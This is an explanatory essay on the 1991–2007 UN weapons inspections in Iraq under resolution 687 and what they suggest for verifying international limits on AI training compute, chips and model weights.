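# The Iraq weapons inspections under resolution 687 as a precedent for mandated inspection of AI facilities

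## What was the Iraq inspection regime, and what would its AI counterpart inspect?

The Iraq weapons inspections were a disarmament program that the United Nations Security Council imposed after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors from two successive UN commissions and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. They supervised the destruction of what they found and monitored factories that could have made more. They worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003, with wider rights of access than any treaty inspectorate has had.

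Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would raise a similar problem. If a state promised not to train AI models above a certain size, other states would want to know whether it was keeping the promise. The computers used for such training sit in large buildings that inspectors could in principle enter.

### From the invasion of Kuwait to the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned trade with Iraq except in food, medicine and humanitarian supplies, according to Congressional Digest's *Chronology of Events* (2003). A US-led coalition began an air war on 17 January 1991 and a ground offensive the next month. Kuwait was free by 26 February, according to NNBW's *Iraq-Crisis Chronology*. Iraq's government survived the defeat. The Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Its preamble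 cited Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons, its unprovoked ballistic missile attacks, and reports held by other governments that it had tried to acquire material for nuclear weapons.

Those terms gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its prohibited weapons and required it to accept inspections on its soil. The ceasefire would take effect only when Iraq accepted the terms, which it did on 6 April. The United Nations record for that month contains the Council's confirmation that the ceasefire was in force. An article in The Conversation stresses that the terms were a condition for ending hostilities, not a negotiated agreement. The trade embargo gave Iraq another reason to comply, because it would last until the Council agreed that disarmament was complete.

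The Council allowed 45 days for drawing up a plan and another 45 for setting up a commission, starting inspections and taking possession of the weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the closing chapter of the commission's own history, reports that many Council members and the inspectors themselves assumed the work might last no more than a year. The Council did not end the inspection mandate until sixteen years after the resolution.

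### Who inspected what

| Category | What Iraq had to give up | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Nuclear weapons, material usable in them, and related research and production facilities | IAEA throughout |
| Chemical | Weapons, stocks of agents, and research and production facilities | UNSCOM, then UNMOVIC |
| Biological | The same as for chemical weapons | UNSCOM, then UNMOVIC |
| Missiles | Ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, their major parts, and repair and production facilities | UNSCOM, then UNMOVIC |

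The IAEA took the nuclear work because it already had inspectors who checked civilian nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including in Iraq before the war. Nothing comparable existed for the other weapons categories. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) explains that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, that diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1991, and that missiles had no international verification system even in 2007. The Council therefore created a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and had to let it develop its procedures as it worked.

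The split between UNSCOM and the IAEA was less clean than the table suggests, because UNSCOM supplied the IAEA with aircraft and other support and designated sites that Iraq had not declared for the nuclear inspectors to visit. UNSCOM was small. It began with no more than a dozen officers and experts in New York, and in 1998 it had just over 60 people there and up to 100 at its monitoring center in Baghdad. By October 1996 it had spent close to $120 million, mostly from frozen Iraqi assets and voluntary contributions. That figure excludes a great deal, because governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts, paid their salaries, and provided aircraft and laboratory work.

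In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over its responsibility for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. UNMOVIC's staff, unlike UNSCOM's, were UN employees, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). Iraq did not let UNMOVIC's inspectors in for almost three years. They then carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months, according to a briefing by Demetrius Perricos, UNMOVIC's last head, summarized in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

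### Timeline, 1991 to 2007

Most of these dates come from the United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, its continuation in UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, and UNMOVIC's *Chronology of Main Events*.

- **3 April 1991:** The Council adopts resolution 687.
- **6 April 1991:** Iraq accepts it.
- **18 April 1991:** Iraq declares some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denies having a biological weapons program.
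- **14 May 1991:** An agreement on the inspectors' rights enters into force; the IAEA starts nuclear inspections the same month.
- **9 June 1991:** UNSCOM begins its first chemical weapons inspection.
- **11 October 1991:** The Council approves plans for long-term monitoring, which Iraq rejects until 26 November 1993.
- **1 July 1995:** Iraq admits that it had an offensive biological weapons program.
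- **8 August 1995:** Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's weapons programs, leaves for Jordan, and Iraq then hands over hidden documents.
- **27 March 1996:** The Council approves a system for tracking Iraq's dual-use imports.
- **29 October 1997:** Iraq demands that UNSCOM's American staff leave the country.
- **23 February 1998:** Iraq and the UN Secretary-General agree on special procedures for eight presidential sites.
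- **31 October 1998:** Iraq ends all cooperation with UNSCOM.
- **16 December 1998:** UNSCOM withdraws its inspectors, and American and British air strikes follow.
- **17 December 1999:** The Council replaces UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.
- **8 November 2002:** The Council adopts resolution 1441, which requires a new declaration from Iraq.
- **27 November 2002:** Inspections resume.
- **18 March 2003:** UNMOVIC's inspectors leave on the eve of the US-led invasion (Perricos gave the date as 17 March).
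- **29 June 2007:** The Council ends the mandates of UNMOVIC and of the IAEA's Iraq office.

### Chapter VII and the veto

The Council could impose all this because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, Chapter VII lets it order measures that bind every member state, from trade embargoes to military force. A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let a member withdraw. Iraq obstructed its inspectors, but it had no lawful way to withdraw from the inspections.

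Decisions of this kind need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them by voting against. An abstention is not a veto, so the resolution creating UNMOVIC passed by 11 votes to none even though China, France and Russia abstained along with Malaysia, as reported in Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution* (1999).

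The veto lets a permanent member block new Council measures, and in Iraq it also let a single member keep an existing one in place. The embargo on Iraqi exports would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so any permanent member could prolong it by withholding agreement. Permanent members also influenced appointments. When the Secretary-General nominated Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, to lead UNMOVIC in January 2000, Russia objected and China and France asked for more consultations. Ten days later the Council approved Hans Blix instead.

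### Dual-use technology

Much of what the inspectors had to judge was dual-use, with both permitted civilian uses and prohibited ones. Iraq's main chemical weapons complex operated for years as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production, and Iraq also made biological agents at a plant for foot-and-mouth disease vaccine. Chlorine is used to treat drinking water, but Perricos told the Council in 2007 that insurgents in Iraq had reportedly been combining it with explosives.

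Because of dual-use technology, the inspectors had two jobs, which UNMOVIC called disarmament and monitoring. In disarmament, inspectors assume that prohibited weapons exist and have to find them, account for them and see them destroyed. In monitoring, they check that nobody diverts a legitimate factory to weapons. Disarmament can in principle be finished, but monitoring continues for as long as the factory runs. UNMOVIC thought the same tools could serve both jobs, including no-notice inspections, in which the host learns the target only when the team arrives.

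### Chips, training runs and model weights

Companies train and run modern AI models on AI chips, processors specialized for the calculations involved, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. They install these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power, cooling and fast network links that many chips need to work on one problem.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are close to random when training starts. Software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the developer stops it. The whole computation is called a training run, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) it takes.

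The total computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the duration in seconds. If 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Forty thousand chips would reach the same total in 45 days, and 2,000 chips in about two and a half years. An inspector who counted the chips in a building would therefore know how much training it could do in a given time, but not how much it had done.

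By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and ten trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, much the same as the run above. Running the finished model, called inference, takes about two FLOP per weight for each token it reads or writes, so a thousand-token answer from this model takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Both rules assume that a model uses all its weights on every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. Training is one very large computation done before anyone uses the model, while inference is a series of small computations that continues for as long as the model has users.

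The same chips can train a model and run it for customers, and the two kinds of work overlap. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the model produces many answers, software scores them, and the weights change to favor the better ones. Much of the computing in such a run goes to generating text, as it does when the model serves customers.

### A hypothetical inspectorate for AI

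The AI counterpart of UNSCOM would be a body that the Security Council created by its own decision, with the right to enter data centers and check training runs. No such body exists as of early October 2026. The Council's power to create one is a separate question from whether it would ever agree to do so, and for which states.

An AI inspectorate could do some of the same work as the Iraq inspectors. A data center resembles a dual-use factory, with AI chips as the machinery, and inspectors could visit it, count the equipment and compare the count with a declaration. But because the chips have so many lawful uses, most of the job would be monitoring in UNMOVIC's sense. Inspectors would have to establish which computation the chips had performed, and a rack looks the same after a prohibited run as after a permitted one.

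Model weights fit the comparison badly. UNSCOM could watch Iraq destroy a missile and cross it off a list. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes. They fit on a single drive, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. An inspector who watches one copy being deleted cannot tell whether others remain. An AI inspectorate would therefore be in a weak position once a prohibited model existed. Its best chance would come earlier, during training, when the developer still needs thousands of chips in one or a few places.

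In its chapter on lessons learned, UNMOVIC warned that the authority to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything relevant "is unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections," because the mandate was an enforcement measure at the end of a war that the Council's members had supported. It added that many of the lessons might not apply elsewhere. No state with a large AI industry is in the position Iraq was in during April 1991, and three of the Council's permanent members, the United States, China and France, are home to leading AI developers.

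The same inspectors nevertheless wrote down their lessons for any later UN verification system. According to UN News, in *Iraq*, their final report urged governments to preserve the expertise, which by then included a roster of 350 trained specialists from more than 50 countries. The inspectors' methods depended less on the victory than their powers did, since a monitoring camera works the same way whether the host admitted it by treaty or under threat of force. UNSCOM also had its first team in Iraq within two months of its founding, which shows how quickly a new inspectorate can start in a field that has none.

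Iraq is also a useful hard test of inspection, because the inspectors had nearly the maximum legal access and still could not prove that nothing prohibited remained. Sellström, a former chief inspector, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that UNSCOM was never able to guarantee full compliance. An AI inspectorate with weaker rights would need some advantage that UNSCOM lacked to provide certainty. One possible advantage is a willing host. UNMOVIC contrasted Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past weapons programs and invited inspectors to check. Those inspections went ahead without incident, and the declarations were accepted.

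## What powers did the Security Council give the inspectors?

Resolution 687 set out what Iraq had to give up but left much of the inspectors' authority undefined. The Council and the UN Secretary-General defined the rest between 1991 and 2002, usually after Iraq had found a gap in the rules.

### Section C of resolution 687

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. The resolution's disarmament terms are in section C, paragraphs 7 to 14.

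Paragraph 7 of resolution 687 only invited Iraq to reaffirm the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, and to ratify the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed. Paragraph 8 was binding and required Iraq to accept "unconditionally" that its chemical and biological weapons and prohibited missiles would be destroyed, removed or rendered harmless under international supervision.

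Paragraph 9 gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the location, amount and type of everything that paragraph 8 covered. A special commission, which became UNSCOM, would then inspect the declared sites and any others it designated. If the commission had been restricted to declared sites, Iraq could have limited the inspections by leaving sites out of its declaration. Iraq had to hand over its chemical and biological items to the commission for disposal, but it had to destroy its missiles and launchers itself under the commission's supervision.

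In paragraph 10 the Council required Iraq to promise never to use, develop, build or acquire such weapons again. It asked the Secretary-General to submit a plan within 120 days for monitoring Iraq's compliance. This request led to the long-term system of declarations, cameras, tags and repeat visits that the UN called ongoing monitoring and verification.

The nuclear terms followed the same pattern. The Council invited Iraq to reaffirm the Non-Proliferation Treaty (paragraph 11). It banned nuclear weapons work, set the same fifteen-day deadline for a declaration, and required Iraq to place its weapon-usable material under the IAEA's exclusive control for removal (paragraph 12). It asked the IAEA to inspect and to draw up a separate nuclear monitoring plan, also within 120 days (paragraph 13). Paragraph 14 described all these measures as steps toward a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction,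 but imposed no obligations on other states.

### Paragraph 22 and the ban on Iraqi exports

Paragraph 22 contained the Council's main incentive for Iraq to comply. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a program to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed all the actions in paragraphs 8 to 13. It provided no partial relief for partial compliance. Those paragraphs also covered monitoring, so Iraq could have destroyed every weapon and still not met the second condition if it refused the monitoring plan.

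Other sanctions followed different rules. The Council would review its limits on civilian sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the government's "policies and practices," a much looser test. The arms embargo would last until the Council decided otherwise. Under the text, a disarmed Iraq could therefore expect to sell its oil again but had no similar assurance that it could buy what it wanted with the proceeds.

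Iraq formally accepted the terms, as paragraph 33 required, three days after the vote. Six months later its ambassador, Abdul Amir Al-Anbari, expressed regret for that decision in a debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991). He said Iraq had accepted without a guarantee that sanctions would end because it mistakenly believed the Council would reconsider them in return. He also compared resolution 687 to a mythical tree that kept sprouting unrelated branches. The British ambassador, David Hannay, disputed that the branches were unrelated.

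In 1999 the Council offered a smaller reward that Iraq could earn sooner. Under resolution 1284, it would suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated fully with the inspectors for 120 days after the monitoring system was running. Iraq never qualified, and the Council never gave the agreement that paragraph 22 required. The Council lifted the economic sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion had removed Iraq's government (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2003).

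### The 1991 exchange of letters

Resolution 687 required Iraq to accept on-site inspection but did not spell out what inspectors could do on a site. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar listed their rights in a letter to Iraq dated 6 May 1991, which the United Nations later published with Iraq's reply. UNSCOM's inspectors could:

- enter and leave Iraq without delay, and travel inside it without advance notice
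- enter any site, above or below ground, and inspect any number of sites at once
- designate any site whatsoever for inspection or monitoring
- copy any relevant record or data, remove any relevant item, and conduct interviews
- install monitoring equipment and take photographs from the ground or the air
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis
- use their own radio and satellite links and send mail that Iraq could not censor

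Iraq also had to provide premises free of charge and leave them under UNSCOM's exclusive control. UNSCOM's chairman and members received diplomatic status, and its technical experts received the immunities of experts on UN missions, which include protection from arrest. The agreement took effect when the first team arrived, so it was already in force when Iraq's foreign minister signed his acceptance on 17 May.

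The letter required UNSCOM or the IAEA to tell Iraq which site a team was inspecting, who led the team and roughly how many people were in it. But it set no minimum notice period, so inspectors could carry out no-notice inspections by giving this information at the gate.

The inspectors' right to copy records had no exception for trade secrets. The same wording would cover an AI developer's source code and model weights. An inspectorate with UNSCOM's powers could therefore hold copies of the code and weights it was meant to keep from spreading.

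### Later resolutions

Iraq's first declarations were incomplete, and it blocked inspectors within weeks of their arrival. In August 1991 the Security Council responded by unanimously adopting *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's programs and unrestricted access to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles. Inspectors could fly planes and helicopters throughout the country without interference. Iraq had to answer all their questions and stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry.

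Resolution 707 also ordered Iraq to stop moving or destroying prohibited material. The inspection program was meant to get such material destroyed, but when Iraq destroyed weapons in secret, inspectors could not tell how many there had been. UNMOVIC later concluded that this unilateral destruction had made a full accounting impossible.

Resolution 715, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 11 October 1991, approved the two monitoring plans. It confirmed that UNSCOM could keep designating new locations for inspection and overflight, and it called for a system to track Iraq's imports. The Council approved that system in 1996 in resolution 1051. Resolution 715 set no end date for the monitoring and required the Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA to report on progress at least every six months.

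Resolution 1284 gave UNMOVIC the powers UNSCOM had in 1999. Those powers were subject to the special procedures for presidential sites that the Secretary-General had negotiated in 1998, so UNMOVIC started with weaker access rights than UNSCOM had held in 1991. In return, the Council tried to define the remaining work more clearly. The Washington Institute noted that UNMOVIC had to submit a work program for the Council's approval within sixty days of starting work in Iraq. Trevor Findlay's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, from the Arms Control Association, quotes the requirement that the program cover the "key remaining disarmament tasks." Iraq's obligations under each task were to be "clearly defined and precise." Zanders and colleagues argue that this shifted part of the burden from Iraq to the inspectors, who now had to identify what was missing before Iraq had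 to account for it.

The Council restored and extended the access rights in resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously in November 2002. The text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). The resolution canceled the special treatment of presidential sites and added two powers that UNSCOM had lacked:

- **Private interviews.** The 1991 letters let inspectors conduct interviews but did not guarantee that they could do so without Iraqi officials in the room. Resolution 1441 gave them private access to anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, and Iraq had to list the people who had worked on its weapons programs.
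- **Frozen sites.** Inspectors could stop all movement into and out of a site and the area around it. Zanders and colleagues trace this power to occasions when inspectors waited at the front gate while trucks took equipment and documents out at the back.

The inspectors had a written right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but few scientists agreed to be seen alone, partly because they feared reprisals. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, was reluctant to take scientists and their families abroad for interviews. Findlay thinks interviews abroad would probably have achieved little, since the scientists would have felt intimidated even far from Baghdad.

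Freezing a site would have to work differently in a data center, because an operator could delete logs or send model weights elsewhere over the network even if guards blocked every gate. Inspectors would need authority to preserve stored records and restrict network connections as soon as they arrived.

### Comparison with treaty inspections

IAEA safeguards are the agency's checks on civilian nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a special visit that one member state can request when it suspects another of cheating.

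| | Iraq mandate | IAEA safeguards | Chemical weapons challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Binding Council decisions under Chapter VII | An agreement between the state and the IAEA | A treaty the state has joined, plus a request from another member |
| Notice | None required before the team reached the site | Usually 24 hours or a week for routine visits, with some unannounced | At least 12 hours before the team lands, and up to 108 more before it enters the site |
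| Places covered | Any site, declared or undeclared | Mainly declared nuclear sites, and some others if the state has accepted an additional protocol | Any site, declared or undeclared, under managed access |
| Consequence of refusal | The Council could find a material breach and authorize sanctions or force | The IAEA's board can find non-compliance and report the state to the Council | Members can recommend voluntary sanctions or refer the case to the UN |

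The challenge inspection comes closest to the Iraq model, but it gives the inspected state much more time. The team must reach the site's perimeter within 36 hours of landing. The two sides may then negotiate over the final perimeter for up to 72 hours. Including the initial notice, up to five days can pass between the warning and the inspectors' entry. They then have 84 hours to inspect, unless the state agrees to more. A three-quarters majority of the treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection before it begins.

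The 1991 letters contained none of the limits used in managed access, where the parties agree to restrict an inspection to protect secrets unrelated to the matter being checked. Under managed access, a host may cover computer screens and control panels, or let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps inspectors away from something, it must offer another way to show that nothing prohibited is there.

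While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles leaving the site, but people and private passenger cars are exempt. The exemption does little harm in a treaty meant for finding drums of chemicals, but it would be a serious gap in an AI agreement because an employee could carry a model's weights out on a drive in a pocket.

When Zanders and colleagues wrote in October 2003, no one knew how well the procedure would work under pressure. No state had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first six years, even though some governments had publicly accused others of violating it.

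### The dispute over vagueness

The inspectors' access rights looked absolute, but Iraq argued that its sovereignty put some places off limits. It cited the preamble to resolution 687, in which the Council affirmed all member states' commitment to the "sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence" of Kuwait and Iraq. Iraq objected to inspections of what it called sensitive sites, including military, intelligence and presidential facilities, and questioned visits to private facilities. It also argued that depots of conventional munitions were outside a mandate about weapons of mass destruction.

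Iraq had the weaker legal case on access. The sovereignty language was in the preamble, while the binding paragraphs let UNSCOM designate additional locations, and Iraq had agreed in writing to admit inspectors to any site. UNMOVIC still found that the wording created at least a perception of limits on access, and that some Iraqi protests seemed, on the surface, to reflect legitimate concerns.

Al-Anbari had a better argument about monitoring when he complained in October 1991 that the plan gave UNSCOM "undefined and open-ended powers." Iraq had to report any items that might be used for prohibited purposes, and he asked how anyone could determine the future use of a material that also had civilian uses. UNSCOM could also revise the plan's annexes without the Council's prior approval. Hannay answered that Iraq had brought the strict terms on itself through concealment. It had named its nuclear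 weapons program "Petrochemicals Project Number 3" and had imported parts for a giant gun described as pipes for a petrochemical plant.

Hannay's examples are the best argument for open wording. If the Council had limited inspectors to named sites or types of equipment, Iraq could have moved its work to an unlisted site or relabeled its equipment. The list's drafters would also have depended on what Iraq told them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, went further in *Disarming Iraq*, published before the 2003 war. It argued that inspections were worth doing only on an "anytime-anyplace" basis, because Iraq had used each renegotiation to weaken the inspectors' rights.

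UNMOVIC drew the opposite conclusion from the same history and recommended a mandate as specific as circumstances allow, which the Council would adjust as they changed. It warned that loose language "can and probably will be exploited by both sides," though it conceded that very specific clauses also have drawbacks. Resolution 707 supports UNMOVIC's view, since the Council explicitly mentioned flights, vehicles and the destruction of evidence in it after seeing what Iraq was doing. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, told the Council in October 1991 that Iraq had objected to each new resolution and then grudgingly complied with its general tenor.

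The two positions conflict less if the mandate treats access and obligations separately. Inspectors looking for hidden work need broad rights to choose where they go, because they cannot list the sites in advance. The inspected state needs to know exactly what it must declare and what will end the sanctions against it. Resolution 687 defined both broadly. An AI mandate could keep the broad access, letting inspectors visit any building with a large power supply, but define precisely which training runs an operator must report.

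The Council can define a state's obligations precisely and still leave open what should follow a violation. Resolution 1441 said that false declarations and failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach" and warned of "serious consequences." China, France and Russia declared on the day of the vote that the text excluded any automatic use of force. When Iraq submitted an incomplete declaration the next month, the United States and Britain treated it as sufficient grounds for military action. According to Zanders and colleagues, most other countries saw it as a starting document for inspectors to check and complete.

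The mandate UNMOVIC preferred also depends on the Council being able to agree on changes to it. All fifteen members voted for resolutions 707 and 715 in 1991. In October 1997, five members, including China, France and Russia, abstained on a resolution that demanded access and threatened travel restrictions on Iraqi officials. After UNSCOM withdrew, the Council took a year to agree on its replacement.

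## How was the line drawn between permitted and prohibited activity?

For ballistic missiles, Resolution 687 drew the line at a range of 150 km. Iraq could keep missiles with a range up to that limit and had to give up any that flew farther. As George reported for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, the UN considered 150 km short enough to ensure that Iraq would use the missiles only for defense.

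The Council set a numerical limit on missile range but not on factories, where inspectors relied on lists of dual-use equipment. AI rules would also need a line, and the usual proposal is a limit on the FLOP used in a training run. A FLOP limit is harder to check than a range limit and goes out of date much faster, although it looks just as clear.

### What counted as 150 km

Iraq's older missiles clearly exceeded the 150 km limit. The Soviet-made Scud-B flew about 300 km, and the Al Hussein, Iraq's modified version, about 600 km. Missiles near the limit were harder to judge because the same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, more fuel or a longer engine burn. A builder can therefore test a missile in a heavy configuration and lighten it later. The monitoring plan approved by resolution 715 addressed this by covering any delivery system capable of exceeding 150 km, whatever its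 payload.

That wording still left inspectors guessing about missiles in development. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) calls range alone "an insufficient criterion" for such missiles. The inspectors therefore added limits that they could check by looking at the hardware:

- Liquid-fuel missiles could be no more than 600 mm in diameter.
- Iraq could not convert the SA-2, a Soviet-made anti-aircraft missile, or reuse its parts, to attack targets on the ground.
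- Iraq could not test SA-2 engines with shut-off valves or with modifications for longer flights.

Iraq never formally accepted these limits. It nevertheless built no missiles that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998.

### The Al Samoud 2

Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2 between 1999 and 2002, while no inspectors were in the country. The missile ran on SA-2 engines. According to UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003), Iraq imported about 380 of them outside the UN's import system and took more from some 180 of its own anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq also widened the airframe from 500 to 760 mm, enough for two engines side by side, though inspectors found no sign that it was trying to fit a second one.

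Iraq itself reported the missile in its declaration of 7 December 2002, along with a solid-fuel missile called the Al Fatah. Its own data showed that both had flown farther than allowed. The test counts below are those Blix gave to diplomats, as reported in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* (Aita, 2003). The figures for the longest flights come from UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003).

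| | Al Samoud 2 | Al Fatah |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | 40 | 33 |
| Tests beyond 150 km | 13 | 8 |
| Longest flight | 183 km | 161 km |
| UNMOVIC's decision | Prohibited | None before the war |

In January 2003, Blix told the Council that both missiles could well be prima facie cases of prohibited systems (*Report by Hans Blix*). UNMOVIC had asked Iraq to stop flying them until UNMOVIC completed a technical review.

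In talks in Baghdad, Iraqi officials argued that the Al Samoud 2 was within the limit. According to news reports at the time, they reasoned that the longest flights involved missiles that lacked the full weight of a warhead and guidance system. This was a weak defense under a rule that disregarded payload, but it meant that the test results alone could not settle the matter, and someone had to work out what the missile could do.

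UNMOVIC asked its own staff and a panel of missile experts to assess whether Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed the 150 km limit. The panel met in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003, with experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Russian nominee could not attend. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) reports that every variant of the missile was inherently capable of more than 150 km. On 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to begin destroying the missiles by 1 March.

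Iraq complied, and by 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision, according to a joint statement with UNMOVIC published by the IAEA (2003). Inspectors also erased launch software from a command vehicle, but they left Iraq on 18 March with the work unfinished. In June, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that inspectors had found no evidence of revived weapons programs other than the Al Samoud 2.

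The panel did not decide whether the Al Fatah missile was prohibited. Iraq stated its range as 144 km, but the missile had exceeded the limit in about a quarter of its tests, and the experts wanted more data before they assessed it. The inspectors had to leave before they could get the data.

### "Capable of being modified"

The lists of dual-use equipment relied on vaguer tests, such as "capable of being modified", which left both Iraq and the inspectors unsure what the lists covered. An owner can say what a machine does today, but whether someone could adapt it depends on that person's skill, time and tolerance for poor results.

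Sometimes engineers could calculate whether equipment was prohibited. Iraq had repaired two large casting chambers, used to form solid-fuel rocket motors, that UNSCOM had destroyed years earlier. The 2003 panel concluded that the chambers could still produce motors for missiles with ranges well above 150 km. UNMOVIC supervised their destruction, although it had found no evidence that Iraq had used them to make such motors.

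Inspectors could make no such calculation for biological equipment. At Al Hakam, Iraq's dedicated biological weapons plant, they at first assumed that the poor protection against leaks ruled out work with dangerous organisms, because they were applying the safety standards of developed countries. Iraq had worked to lower ones. At the Al Dawrah vaccine plant, they saw that the equipment could make biological agents but accepted the site as civilian because Iraq had not altered its original design. Producing agents there had needed only minor adjustments. A strict reading of "capable of being modified" would have covered Al Dawrah and every other vaccine plant.

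Defining AI hardware presents the same difficulty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, propose a draft agreement that counts hardware designed for other purposes as "AI chips" if someone could effectively repurpose it. They concede that no bright line separates AI chips from others, so their limit on unmonitored hardware depends mainly on how much computing a group of chips can do.

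### Compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and the MIRI draft

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines was due to begin in August 2026.

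The MIRI draft of November 2025 proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

| Training computation | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring |
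| Above 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on further training of an existing model |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Commission guidelines on the AI Act | One sign that a model counts as general-purpose |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft | Ban on any training run |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |

The MIRI ban would have covered models that already existed in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The EU sets a higher threshold and does not prohibit training runs that cross it, so developers have less reason to hide them.

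### Measuring a range and reconstructing a FLOP count

Missile tests take place in the open, where radar and satellites can follow the flight, and UN inspectors in Iraq also watched tests in person. Outside estimates of a missile's range can still be wrong. US intelligence agencies had thought the Al Samoud 2 might reach 300 km, and revised that estimate after Iraq handed over its test data. But the distance a missile flies in a test, from launch point to impact point, is the same for everyone who measures it.

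An outside observer cannot measure any single quantity of that kind in a training run. Inspectors have to estimate the total computation from the number of chips, the running time and utilization (the share of their top speed that the chips reach), and an error in any of these carries through to the result. If inspectors knew that the 20,000 chips in the earlier example had run for 90 days, but could only place utilization between 30% and 50%, the total would lie between 4.7 × 10^25 and 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips had spent some of that time answering customers' questions, the training total would be lower.

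An operator could choose the number format that gives the lower count of operations, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The MIRI draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. Like the missile rule that ignored payload, this prevents the inspected party from choosing a favorable measurement.

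### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The 150 km limit on missile range meant much the same in 2003 as it had in 1991. A FLOP limit is less stable because it is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, performance that takes *C* FLOP to reach today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

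If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. Its training compute would fall from ten times the EU threshold to below it, with no loss of ability. A developer who stayed at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP could by then build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods.

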